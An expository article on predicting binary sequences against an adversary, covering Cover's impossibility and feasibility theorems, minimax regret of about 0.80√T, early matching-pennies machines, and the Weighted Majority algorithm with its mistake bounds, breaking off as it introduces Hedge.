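# Predicting binary sequences against an adversary: Weighted Majority, regret bounds and the limits of forecasting

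## The prediction game and why no forecaster can beat chance on every sequence

Sequential binary prediction is the problem of guessing a string of 0s and 1s one bit at a time, where each bit is revealed only after the guess. Statisticians, information theorists and computer scientists have worked on it since the 1950s, under names such as "prediction of individual sequences" and "prediction with expert advice". This branch of forecasting theory makes no assumption about where the bits come from, whereas most others do, for instance that every bit is an independent toss of the same biased coin. The bits may record rain, the daily direction of a share price, or the choices of an opponent who has read the forecaster's program and wants it to fail.

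No method can guarantee being right more than half the time on every sequence. But a method can guarantee doing almost as well as the best predictor on a list fixed beforehand, whatever the bits turn out to be. The shortfall grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

### Rounds, payoffs and bets

In each round, the forecaster predicts one bit and then sees it, and a game lasts T rounds. The obvious score is the number of mistakes, but *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs* (Andoni and Panigrahy, 2013) uses the payoff, which is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones. Its example is a stock that moves up or down by exactly one dollar a day and a player who wins or loses a dollar on each guess.

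The two scores carry the same information. A forecaster with M mistakes has T − M right guesses, so the payoff is T − 2M, and M is (T − payoff)/2. For example, 45 mistakes in 100 rounds give a payoff of 10. Each mistake avoided raises the payoff by two, so the gap between two forecasters is twice as large in payoff as in mistakes. Papers in this field use both units, so two published constants that differ by a factor of two may describe the same result.

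The arithmetic is simpler if the bits are +1 and −1 rather than 1 and 0. The product of guess and bit is then +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, and the payoff is the sum of these products. This extends naturally to fractional bets, where the forecaster bets a number f between −1 and +1 on the next bit b and earns f × b. Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010), in *Prediction strategies without loss*, treat the sign of f as the guess and its size as the forecaster's confidence. A bet of 0 is equivalent to skipping the round.

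A fractional bet f has the same expected payoff as a randomised guess. Suppose a forecaster guesses +1 with probability (1 + f)/2, which is 0.7 when f = 0.4, and −1 otherwise. If the bit b is +1, the guess is right with probability 0.7 and wrong with probability 0.3, so the expected payoff is 0.4. If b is −1, the expected payoff is −0.4. In both cases the expected payoff is f × b, and the probability of a mistake is (1 − f × b)/2.

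The game also covers forecasters who state probabilities. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1993) scores a stated probability p of rain by its distance from the outcome y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. That distance, |p − y|, equals the chance of being wrong when guessing "rain" with probability p and "no rain" otherwise. A theorem about bets therefore also applies to randomised guesses and to probabilities scored this way. It does not automatically apply to other scores, such as the squared distance.

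### Experts, height and regret

In this literature, an expert is any rule or source that makes a prediction in every round, even if it has no expertise. The number of experts is N. The smallest interesting case has N = 2 and consists of the constant experts, one of which always predicts 1 and the other always 0.

With bits written as +1 and −1, the expert that always predicts +1 earns the sum of the bits, which Andoni and Panigrahy call the height of the sequence. The expert that always predicts −1 earns minus the height, so the better of the two earns the absolute value of the height. For example, a sequence with 60 bits equal to +1 and 40 equal to −1 has height 20, and the expert that always predicts +1 earns 20 on it with 40 mistakes.

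Regret is how much worse the forecaster did than the best expert in hindsight. A forecaster with 55 right guesses on that same sequence has a payoff of 10, so its regret is 10 in payoff, or 5 in mistakes. The benchmark is demanding because nobody knows during the game which expert will finish best. It is also lenient, since a forecaster can do badly and still have no regret if every expert does just as badly. Regret can be negative. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, a forecaster who always guesses the opposite of the last bit is right in every round after the first, while both constant experts only break even over an even number of rounds.

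### Who picks the bits

The adversary picks the bits. By convention, it knows the forecaster's entire algorithm but not the outcome of the current coin toss. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence before the game starts, while an adaptive one chooses each bit in response to the forecaster's earlier guesses. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Statistical Learning and Sequential Prediction*, model the oblivious adversary as a single fixed sequence and the adaptive one as a series of functions, one per round, that map the forecaster's past moves to the next bit.

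An adversary who knows a deterministic forecaster's algorithm can work out every guess in advance, so it gains nothing by choosing bits adaptively instead of fixing the sequence beforehand. If a randomised forecaster's probabilities depend only on the past bits, and not on its own earlier guesses, an adaptive adversary can force no more expected regret than the worst fixed sequence would. The earlier guesses give the adversary no information about the next probability that it can't already get from the bits.

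Regret scores each expert on the bits that actually came. An adaptive adversary might have chosen other bits if the forecaster had followed that expert from the start, and regret does not account for this.

### Inverting every guess

If the forecaster is deterministic, the past bits determine its next guess. The adversary can compute that guess and pick the opposite bit in every round, so the forecaster makes T mistakes in T rounds, for a payoff of −T. Wu and Szpankowski (2024), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, call this "Cover's impossibility result", after a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover.

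On the same sequence, exactly one of the two constant experts is wrong in each round, so their mistakes add up to T and the better one makes at most T/2. The forecaster is wrong in all T rounds, so its regret is at least T/2 in mistakes, or T in payoff. This holds for every deterministic rule, even when the only experts are two that ignore the data.

Predicting the majority of past bits works well when the bits are independent tosses of one biased coin, but Rakhlin and Sridharan point out that it fails on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …. If the rule guesses 1 whenever there is a tie, it first guesses 1 when the bit is 0, then guesses 0 when the bit is 1, which restores the tie. After 100 rounds it has made 100 mistakes, while each constant expert has made 50.

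If the forecaster randomises, the adversary can no longer be sure of forcing a mistake in every round. A forecaster that guesses by tossing a fair coin makes T/2 mistakes in expectation on every sequence. But the adversary can still pick whichever bit the forecaster is less likely to guess, which makes the chance of a mistake at least one half in every round. So for any forecaster, randomised or not, there is a sequence on which it makes at least T/2 mistakes in expectation.

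### Every gain has a matching loss

The inverting adversary produces one sequence on which a forecaster does badly. Averaged over all 2^T sequences of length T, every forecaster is right exactly half the time.

The forecaster's bet f in round t depends only on the first t − 1 bits. Of the sequences that start with any given t − 1 bits, half have +1 in round t, where the bet earns f, and half have −1, where it earns −f, so the earnings from that round cancel. This is true for every choice of those bits and every round, so the payoffs over all 2^T sequences add up to zero.

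Rakhlin's lecture notes, *Online Methods in Machine Learning*, present the same argument in terms of probability. Averaging over all sequences is the same as generating the bits with a fair coin, and a guess made before a fair toss is right with probability one half. Kapralov and Panigrahy apply this to gambling and conclude that an algorithm with a positive expected payoff on some sequence must lose on another.

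Three rounds are few enough to check by hand. Take the rule "repeat the last bit, and open with 1".

| Sequence | Guesses | Right | Payoff | Better constant expert's payoff | Regret in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| 110 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
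| 001 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | +1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 of 24 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The rule is right 12 times out of 24, and the payoffs sum to zero. It guesses all three bits correctly on one sequence, two on three sequences, one on three others, and none on the last. Any other deterministic rule would give the same 1, 3, 3, 1 pattern, because the rule and a list of hits and misses together determine the bits. If the rule opens with 1 and misses, the first bit was 0, which fixes the next guess, and so on. Each of the eight possible hit-and-miss lists therefore belongs to exactly one sequence, so changing a deterministic rule changes which sequences get the good scores but not how many do.

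### From absolute to relative guarantees

Rakhlin points out that a forecaster who expects certain sequences, such as those people produce when they try to type at random, can still score well on them by accepting losses on sequences that are unlikely to occur. Cover's theorem, also from 1965, describes which ways of spreading scores across sequences are possible.

Because gains on some sequences are balanced by losses on others, no forecaster can guarantee being right more than half the time on every sequence. Flipping a coin achieves half on average without looking at the data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore call a naive worst-case analysis "fruitless" and instead look for a forecaster that makes only slightly more mistakes than the best expert. Their intuition for why this might work is that most sequences look random to both the forecaster and the experts, as long as there aren't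 too many experts, so the best expert does little better than the forecaster. The hard sequences have some structure that one expert exploits, and the forecaster has to notice quickly which expert is doing well and copy it. Algorithms such as Weighted Majority do this by shifting weight away from experts that err.

The table also shows why the promise can only be "almost as well". The better constant expert, picked in hindsight for each sequence, has an average payoff of 12/8 = 1.5, while every forecaster averages zero. Every forecaster's regret therefore averages 1.5 in payoff, or 0.75 in mistakes, over the eight sequences, and is at least that large on at least one of them.

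The list of experts has to stay limited as well. Suppose there is one expert for each of the 2^T sequences, each predicting its own sequence regardless of what happens. One of them will always be perfect, so the forecaster's regret equals its own number of mistakes, which is at least T/2 on some sequence. Rakhlin and Sridharan prove a similar "no free lunch" theorem, showing that once the comparison class can fit any data, an adversary who tosses fair coins makes the forecaster's choices irrelevant. Anything a person knows or suspects about the sequence has to enter through the choice of experts.

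The experts still don't have to describe how the bits arise. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, a 2010 paper on such problems, takes its statement of purpose from Cover and Shenhar, who wrote in 1977 of procedures that "exploit any apparent order in the sequence" without assuming an underlying distribution.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

A sequence may be unpredictable because fair coin flips produced it. Rakhlin and Li (2015) note in *Mathematics of Machine Learning* that nobody can correctly predict more than half of completely random bits in expectation, although a forecaster may get lucky on a particular sequence. This limit is a property of the source rather than the string, since a fair coin can produce a hundred 1s in a row, the same string that a machine stuck on 1 would produce.

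A sequence may also be unpredictable because an adversary chose it to defeat a particular forecaster. It is then unpredictable relative to that forecaster, and may itself be very simple. The alternating sequence that defeats the majority rule is easy for a forecaster who alternates predictions.

The word can also mean that no predictor in a given class can predict the sequence well. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) makes this precise for finite-state predictors, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states whose guess depends only on the current state. It defines the finite-state predictability of an infinite sequence as the smallest long-run fraction of errors that such machines can achieve on it, from 0 for perfect predictability to 1/2 for total unpredictability. The value depends on which machines are allowed. For the alternating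 sequence, the smallest fraction is 1/2 with single-state machines, which are the constant experts, and 0 with two-state machines.

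## The first predicting machines and Cover's theorem, 1953 to 1965

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Labs, each built a machine that played matching pennies by guessing a person's next choice. In every round the player and the machine each pick heads or tails, and the machine wins if the picks agree. A player who picks by tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds in the long run, whatever the machine does. But most people try to make unpredictable picks in their heads, and they fall into habits that a machine can record.

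Hagelbarger built his machine from relays, the electrical switches of the telephone network, and published a description in 1956. The abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* gives a commercial motive for the work, which is that a computer that adjusts to its surroundings might be valuable to telephone companies because they serve large numbers of people whose needs keep changing. In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020), Breazu, Volovici and colleagues quote the rules from Hagelbarger's paper and rebuild both machines in software.

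SEER distinguishes eight states of play, according to whether it won the play before last, whether it then kept its pick or switched, and whether it won the last play. Each state has a counter, which goes up by one when keeping the pick would have won and down by one when switching would have won. The counter stops at +3 and −3, so the opponent's old habits soon stop affecting SEER's picks. SEER also stores the results of its last two plays in each state. If it won both, it follows the counter, and if it won one, it follows the counter with odds of three to one. If it lost both, it picks at random.

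Shannon's machine needed about half as many relays. His 1953 memorandum, quoted at length in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), describes the eight situations from the player's side. In one, the player has won, played the same again and lost, and may now play the same or differently. If he made the same choice the last two times this situation arose, the machine predicts that he will do so again. Otherwise it picks at random. The machine stores two bits for each situation, 16 in all.

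Hagelbarger recorded 5,218 wins for SEER in 9,795 plays against people, or about 53 per cent, a small edge that luck alone would almost never produce over so many plays. He also reported that an umpire machine connected SEER to Shannon's smaller machine for several thousand games, and Shannon's machine won by about 55 to 45. In the simulation by Breazu and colleagues, ten games of 100 plays each averaged 55.8 to 44.2. Other reports of games against people are vaguer. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016), in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning*, write that by some accounts the machine predicted untrained players better than half the time. According to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone, Shannon's machine "beat all comers".

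Neither machine came with a guarantee. The success of Shannon's machine against visitors depended on their not exploiting its rule, since a player who knows the rule can win three rounds out of four. In each of the eight situations separately, he repeats his previous move twice, then changes it twice, and so on. When he has just repeated twice or changed twice in a situation, the machine predicts that he will do so again, and he does the opposite. Otherwise the machine guesses at random and wins half the time. The two cases alternate, so the machine wins a quarter of the rounds.

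### Hannan and Blackwell

Mathematicians in the same decade looked for methods that no opponent could beat like this. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, name David Blackwell, James Hannan and Herbert Robbins as the pioneers, and note that they already used randomisation to get a small regret where it would otherwise be impossible. Hannan proved in 1957 that a player who repeats the same game many times can bring his average payoff as close as he likes to that of the best single action in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell reached the same result from his more general 1956 theorem about games whose payoffs are vectors. He also studied a smaller problem in *The prediction of sequences* (2003), first circulated as a RAND Corporation memorandum in October 1955. A forecaster watches a sequence of 0s and 1s for as long as he likes and then announces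 that the next two bits will not be 1 followed by 0. If the bits are fair coin tosses, he is right with probability 3/4 whenever he makes the announcement, so no method can guarantee more. Blackwell showed that a method can guarantee a probability as close to 3/4 as one wishes against every sequence, but that no method can guarantee 3/4 itself.

### Cover's theorem

In Blackwell's problem, coin tosses limit how well any method can be guaranteed to perform, and some method nearly reaches that limit on every sequence. In a 1965 paper, Thomas Cover proved a similar result for the whole bit prediction game, in which the forecaster can reach the limit exactly.

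Suppose someone writes down, for each of the 2^T sequences of length T, the payoff they would like to earn if that sequence comes. This list is a payoff function. It is feasible if some forecaster earns at least the listed amount on every sequence. Since every forecaster's payoffs average zero over all sequences, a feasible list cannot average more than zero. Cover showed that there is little else to check:

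Suppose that flipping any one bit of any sequence changes the payoff function g by at most 2. Then g is feasible if and only if its average over all 2^T sequences is at most zero.

Some papers state an equivalent version of the theorem in terms of mistakes. The target is then a fraction of wrong guesses for each sequence. These fractions must average at least one half over all sequences, and flipping one bit of a sequence may change its fraction by at most 1/T.

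The condition on flips comes from the limit on bets. A single round earns between −1 and +1, so a forecaster's total scores on two sequences that differ only in their last bit can differ by at most 2. For earlier bits the condition is stricter than necessary. The rule "repeat the last bit, and open with 1" earns +3 on 111 and −1 on 101, a difference of 4, because flipping the middle bit also changes the next guess. *Optimal amortized regret in every interval* (Panigrahy and Popat, 2013) gives a looser condition that is still sufficient: a flip may change g by at most 2 on average over the bits still to come.

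Rakhlin and Sridharan emphasise how much work Cover's theorem saves. A single calculation about coin tosses determines whether some forecaster can perform to a given standard on every sequence, so there is no need to search through all possible forecasters and test each against its worst case.

### The proof, from the last round backwards

Suppose that the first T − 1 bits have come, that s stands for those bits, and that the forecaster has earned w so far. A last bet of f brings its total to w + f if the last bit is +1 and to w − f if it is −1. To meet the target in both cases, the forecaster needs

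w + f ≥ g(s, +1) and w − f ≥ g(s, −1).

Adding the two inequalities removes f and leaves

w ≥ [g(s, +1) + g(s, −1)] / 2.

So the forecaster must enter the last round with at least the average of the two targets. That amount is also enough, because the bet

f = [g(s, +1) − g(s, −1)] / 2

then meets both. Flipping the last bit changes g by at most 2, so this bet lies between −1 and +1, as the game requires. Rakhlin and Li point out that the proof uses the condition on flips only to keep the bet in this range.

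The amount needed before the last round is a payoff function on sequences of T − 1 bits. Flipping one bit changes it by at most 2, since it is the average of two numbers that each change by at most 2. The same step therefore applies to round T − 1, then to round T − 2, and so on back to round 1. Each step replaces two targets with their average, so the amount the forecaster needs before round 1 is the average of g over all 2^T sequences. The forecaster starts at zero, so it can meet the target if and only if that average is zero or less.

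The proof also supplies the algorithm. After any initial bits s, the bet is half the difference between two expected futures:

f = ½ × (average of g over all sequences starting with s, +1, minus the average over all those starting with s, −1).

Rakhlin calls this strategy an equalizer because it leaves the forecaster in the same position relative to its target whichever bit comes next. On every sequence, the forecaster earns exactly g if g averages zero, and exactly 3 more than g if g averages −3.

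The forecaster's treatment of future bits as coin tosses comes from the repeated averaging in the proof and involves no assumption about the source. The guarantee holds however the later bits arise, including when an adversary chooses them.

Averaging over every possible future takes too long for a general g, since 50 remaining rounds allow more than 10^15 continuations. Rakhlin and Sridharan describe a shortcut in which the forecaster tosses coins each round to generate one random future, computes g with +1 and with −1 in the current position, and bets half the difference. On average this bet equals the one from averaging over every future, so the expected payoff on each sequence stays the same.

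### The smallest regret against two constant experts

The better of the two constant experts earns |h|, where h is the height of the sequence. An ideal forecaster would have the payoff function g = |h|. This is not feasible, because |h| is never negative and is usually positive, so its average exceeds zero. The obvious repair is to subtract a constant R from every entry:

g = |h| − R.

Flipping a bit changes the height h by 2, so it changes |h| by at most 2, and Cover's theorem applies. The function is feasible exactly when R is at least the average of |h| over all sequences. That average is the expected absolute height of a random walk that starts at zero, after T steps of +1 or −1 with equal probability.

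No forecaster can do better. As in the three-round example, for any T, every forecaster's regret averaged over all sequences equals the average of |h|, so some sequence must produce a regret at least that large. An adversary can force this much regret in expectation by tossing a fair coin, without knowing anything about the forecaster. The minimax regret, the smallest regret that any forecaster can guarantee against the worst adversary, therefore equals the average of |h|.

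The expected |h| after T tosses equals the expected number of rounds that begin with the two constant experts tied. A toss made when the walk is at zero always raises |h| from 0 to 1, while any other toss raises or lowers |h| by 1 with equal probability, so its expected change is zero. In a three-round game, the experts are tied at the start and, with probability 1/2, after two tosses, so the expected |h| is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, as before.

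After 2k tosses the probability of a level score is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 2k, divided by 4^k. For large k this is close to 1/√(πk). Adding these probabilities over the whole game gives

minimax regret ≈ √(2T/π) ≈ 0.80√T in payoff, or 0.40√T in mistakes.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, credit this limiting value to Cover and prove that the minimax regret lies between about 0.35√T and 0.5√T mistakes for every T. They also show that adding every expert who states the same probability in all rounds, such as 70 per cent, does not raise the minimax regret. In terms of bets, such an expert stakes a fixed amount c between −1 and +1 and earns c × h, which is never more than |h|. The link with coin tosses holds for any list of experts whose predictions ignore the past bits, but exact values are much harder to find for three or more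 experts who can react to the game.

For the two constant experts, the optimal bet is the probability that the final height would be positive minus the probability that it would be negative, if the current round were left out and coin tosses decided all the later ones. Suppose the first 50 of 100 rounds have produced 28 ones and 22 zeros, so the height is 6. With 49 rounds left after the current one, the bet is about 0.61, which means guessing 1 with probability 0.80. If the height is 6 after 94 rounds, the five rounds left after the current one cannot overturn the lead, so the forecaster bets everything on 1.

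The shortcut with one random future is even simpler here. The forecaster tosses a coin for each later round, adds the results to the bits already seen, and guesses the majority bit, tossing again to break a tie.

### Two rounds in full

For T = 2, the four sequences have heights h of 2, 0, 0 and −2. The average of |h| is 1, so the minimax regret, measured in payoff, is also 1. The payoff function |h| − 1 assigns +1 to the sequences 11 and 00, and −1 to 10 and 01.

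The two sequences that start with 1 have targets +1 and −1, which average 0. The targets for the two that start with 0 also average 0, so the first bet is 0 and the forecaster guesses by tossing a fair coin. If the first bit is 1, the target is +1 for a second 1 and −1 for a 0. Half the difference is +1, so the forecaster guesses 1 with certainty. If the first bit is 0, the same calculation gives −1, and the forecaster guesses 0.

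| Sequence | Better constant expert's payoff | Bet in round 1 | Bet in round 2 | Forecaster's payoff | Regret in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 00 | 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The regret is the same in every row. A forecaster who tosses a fair coin in both rounds also has an average regret of 1, but the regret is 2 on the sequences 00 and 11, and zero on 01 and 10.

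### One hundred rounds

For an even number of rounds T, the average of |h| is exactly T times the probability that T tosses give equal numbers of heads and tails. When T = 100, that probability is 0.0796, so the regret is 7.96 units of payoff, or 3.98 mistakes. The approximation √(2T/π) gives 7.98 units of payoff.

The optimal forecaster thus has an expected payoff of |h| − 7.96 on every sequence of 100 bits. If 60 of them are ones, the height is 20 and the payoff is 12.04, so the forecaster guesses 56 bits right, compared with 60 for the better constant expert. With 54 ones, the height is 8 and the payoff is only 0.04. These payoffs are expectations over the forecaster's own coin tosses. In a single game, the number of right guesses varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of at most 5.

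| Number of the more common bit | Payoff | Expected right guesses | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −7.96 | 46.0 | 8.0% |
| 51 | −5.96 | 47.0 | 15.6% |
| 52 | −3.96 | 48.0 | 14.7% |
| 53 | −1.96 | 49.0 | 13.3% |
| 54 | +0.04 | 50.0 | 11.6% |
| 55 to 59 | +2.04 to +10.04 | 51.0 to 55.0 | 31.1% |
| 60 or more | +12.04 or more | 56.0 or more | 5.7% |

The payoff is positive on 48 per cent of the sequences, although nearly a quarter of these have exactly 54 of one bit and yield almost nothing. The forecaster gains 4.97 on average when the payoff is positive and loses 4.66 on average on the other 52 per cent. The gains and losses cancel when averaged over all sequences, as they must for any forecaster.

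This forecaster does worse than chance on balanced sequences, whatever other order they contain. For example, the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … is easy to continue, but the forecaster gets only 46 of its 100 bits right in expectation, because its payoff function rewards only an excess of one bit over the other. A designer who expects alternation has to choose a different payoff function.

### Why the shortfall grows like √T

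Each coin toss moves the height h by +1 or −1, independently of the others, so the moves largely cancel. After T tosses, the average of h² is exactly T, because the square of each toss contributes 1 and the products of different tosses average zero. The height is therefore typically about √T above or below zero. In 100 tosses, an excess of 8 or 10 of one bit over the other is not unusual.

Early in the game, the forecaster cannot tell whether a lead comes from chance or will keep growing. It loses if it bets heavily on a small lead that then reverses, but if it waits, it misses the early part of a real trend. The regret of 0.80√T results from this uncertainty and matches the average lead that chance alone produces.

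With a fixed imbalance between ones and zeros, the height soon outgrows the regret. If 60 per cent of the bits are ones, the height is T/5, which rises from 20 after 100 rounds to 2,000 after 10,000, while the regret rises only from about 8 to about 80. The guaranteed share of right guesses therefore rises from 56 per cent to 59.6 per cent and approaches 60 as the game gets longer. Rakhlin and Li compare this with the easy case in which the bits are independent tosses of one biased coin and the forecaster guesses the majority of past bits. In that case, the share of mistakes also tends to the share of the rarer bit, with an error of order 1/√T. A randomised forecaster gets the same long-run result on every individual sequence, with no assumption about its source.

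The break-even point moves towards balance in the same way. A payoff above zero requires about 54 per cent of one bit when T = 100, 50.4 per cent when T = 10,000 and 50.04 per cent when T is a million. In long games about 42 per cent of all sequences have a positive guarantee, and this proportion stays stable because the heights of random sequences also scale with √T. In the limit h/√T follows the standard normal distribution, and a standard normal variable is more than 0.80 from zero with probability 0.425. The figure of 48 per cent at T = 100 is higher only because heights come in steps of 2 and a height of 8 is just above the break-even point. In long games the forecaster earns an average of about 0.57√T on the favourable sequences and loses about 0.42√T on the rest.

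A positive payoff is weak evidence that the source has any bias, because a fair coin produces one in more than two games out of five. For sequences near the break-even point, the constant in front of √T matters as much as the square root itself. If the regret were √T instead of 0.80√T, a forecaster of 100 bits would need more than 55 of one kind to come out ahead. Andoni and Panigrahy mention investment settings in which the experts' payoffs barely exceed the order of √T, so the exact constant can determine whether the result is a gain or a loss.

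### What the optimal forecaster has to know

Cover's algorithm must be given the number of rounds in advance, because the right bet on a lead of 6 depends on how many rounds remain. Andoni and Panigrahy object that in practice a forecaster often does not know when the game will stop.

Averaging over imagined futures is harder when the experts are not constant, because the forecaster has to work out what each expert would predict in those futures. The forecaster can compute this for a rule such as "repeat the last bit", but a meteorologist who studies the radar every morning cannot say what she would predict after a month of invented weather. Rakhlin notes that the argument from Cover's theorem requires experts whose predictions the forecaster can simulate, whereas methods that weight experts by their past mistakes need only the predictions the experts actually make.

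## Weighted Majority and its regret bounds, 1988 to 1998

Between 1988 and 1998, computer scientists worked out what performance a forecaster can guarantee by counting each expert's past mistakes and giving more weight to the experts who have made fewer. Their bounds hold for any set of N experts.

### One perfect expert

Suppose one of the N experts never makes a mistake, but the forecaster does not know which. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, points out that a forecaster who follows the majority of all the experts may still be wrong every time.

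The halving algorithm follows the majority vote of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever that vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong, and the forecaster drops them. The perfect expert always stays, so the list can halve at most log2 N times, and the forecaster makes at most that many mistakes however long the game lasts. With 1,000 experts, the limit is nine mistakes.

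The method breaks down if every expert errs at least once, because the list eventually becomes empty. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992), first presented in 1989, Littlestone and Warmuth solve this by reducing a mistaken expert's influence rather than removing the expert. They mention a 1988 paper in which Alfredo DeSantis, George Markowsky and Mark Wegman combined probability forecasts in a similar way.

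### Weighted Majority step by step

The algorithm has one parameter, β, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, add up the weights of the experts who predict 1 and of those who predict 0, and guess the bit with the larger total.
3. When the bit is revealed, multiply the weight of every mistaken expert by β.

An expert with m mistakes therefore has weight β^m. Setting β to 0 gives the halving algorithm again. The original version changes the weights only after the vote is wrong, but Littlestone and Warmuth's mistake bound is the same if the weights change in every round. This example uses every-round updates, with three experts and β = 1/2.

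| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Predictions of A, B, C | Weight for 1 | Weight for 0 | Guess | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.25, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |

In round 3 expert C outvotes A and B together, because A has already made two mistakes and B one. In round 4 the forecaster follows C, both are wrong, and C loses half its weight. After five rounds A has made four mistakes, B two, C one, and the forecaster two.

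### The proof by total weight

Let W be the sum of the weights, M the number of mistakes the forecaster makes, and m the number the best expert makes. The proof, which Charikar sets out for β = 1/2, bounds W from above and below.

The total weight W of the N experts starts at N. When the forecaster makes a mistake, the experts who predicted the wrong bit hold at least half of W. The algorithm then halves their weights, so W falls by at least a quarter. In other rounds W may shrink but never grows. After M mistakes, W is therefore at most N × (3/4)^M.

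The best expert alone still has weight (1/2)^m, so W cannot be smaller than that:

(1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M.

Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for M gives

M ≤ (m + log2 N) / log2(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log2 N).

If the best of 1,000 experts makes 20 mistakes, the forecaster makes at most 72. The proof assumes nothing about the bits or about how the experts' errors are related. It works because each mistake by the forecaster reduces W, the experts' total weight, but W can't fall below the weight of the best expert, which stays relatively high if that expert makes few mistakes.

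The initial weights can be unequal. If they add up to 1 and an expert starts with weight w, log2(1/w) replaces log2 N in the bound relative to that expert. A forecaster who finds some experts more plausible can give them larger initial weights, which strengthens the guarantee relative to them and weakens it relative to the rest. The list of experts can also be infinite. Littlestone and Warmuth give the i-th expert an initial weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the bound relative to that expert grows only with the logarithm of i.

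### Why a deterministic vote pays double

A gentler penalty lowers the factor of 2.41. For any β above 0, the same proof gives

M ≤ [m log2(1/β) + log2 N] / log2(2/(1 + β)).

With β = 0.9, the mistake bound is about 2.05m + 13.5 log2 N. As β approaches 1, the coefficient of m approaches 2, but the coefficient of log2 N grows without limit.

No deterministic rule can reduce the factor multiplying the best expert's mistakes below 2. An adversary that always inverts the forecast forces at least twice as many mistakes as the better constant expert makes. Littlestone and Warmuth extend the argument to larger lists of experts. Suppose an adversary can force k mistakes on any deterministic forecaster even when some expert is perfect. It first forces k − 1 of them, leaving at least two experts who have made no mistakes but disagree on some question. It then asks that question 2m + 1 times and makes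 the forecaster wrong each time. One of the two experts is right in most of these rounds, so that expert makes at most m mistakes, while the forecaster has made k + 2m. With 1,000 experts whose predictions the adversary can choose freely, k is 9, so the adversary can force any deterministic forecaster to make 49 mistakes while the best expert makes at most 20.

The gap between 49 and 72 leaves some room for a better vote. In *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (1994), Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues found one for a forecaster who knows that the best expert will make at most k mistakes. They replace each expert with many variants, each reversing the expert's prediction in up to k rounds. One variant of the best expert reverses all of that expert's mistakes and nothing else, so it is always right, and the forecaster can run the halving algorithm on the variants.

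The forecaster doesn't have to list the variants, because binomial coefficients count how many of each expert's variants remain. These counts serve as the expert's weight. Since halving needs to drop variants only after its own mistakes, the length of the game does not matter either. The number of mistakes is at most the largest whole number q for which

q ≤ log2 N + log2 [C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k)],

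where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of q. For 1,000 experts and k = 20, this gives 65 mistakes. Weighted Majority guarantees 70 with the best choice of β.

When the experts greatly outnumber the best expert's mistakes, the binomial weights give the smallest possible worst-case bound. The proof uses the mathematician Stanisław Ulam's guessing game, in which one player tries to identify a hidden number by asking yes-or-no questions and the other may lie a fixed number of times. The hidden number corresponds to the best expert, and the lies correspond to that expert's mistakes.

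### Randomising the vote

The factor of two comes from close votes. When just over half the weight is on the wrong bit, a deterministic forecaster makes a full mistake, while the weighted average of the experts' mistakes is only about half. The randomised version of Weighted Majority removes this penalty by guessing 1 with a probability equal to the share of the weight on 1. This is equivalent to picking one expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and copying its prediction.

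Let F be the share of the weight on the wrong bit in a given round. The probability of a mistake is then exactly F, and the expected number of mistakes over the game is the sum of the F's. The update multiplies W by 1 − (1 − β)F, which is at most e^(−(1 − β)F). Comparing the final W with the best expert's weight as before gives

expected mistakes ≤ [m ln(1/β) + ln N] / (1 − β).

Charikar calculates the bound as 1.39m + 2 ln N for β = 1/2 and 1.15m + 4 ln N for β = 3/4. The factor on m now approaches 1 as β approaches 1, so over a long game the forecaster's rate of mistakes can get arbitrarily close to the best expert's.

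### Hedge and the square-root bound

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, removed the restriction to right and wrong guesses. They describe a gambler who divides a fixed wager among his friends before each race, according to how well they have done so far. Their algorithm, Hedge, allows each friend, or expert, any loss between 0 and 1 and after each round multiplies that expert's weight by β raised to the loss. For bit prediction, Hedge is the same as randomised Weighted Majority.

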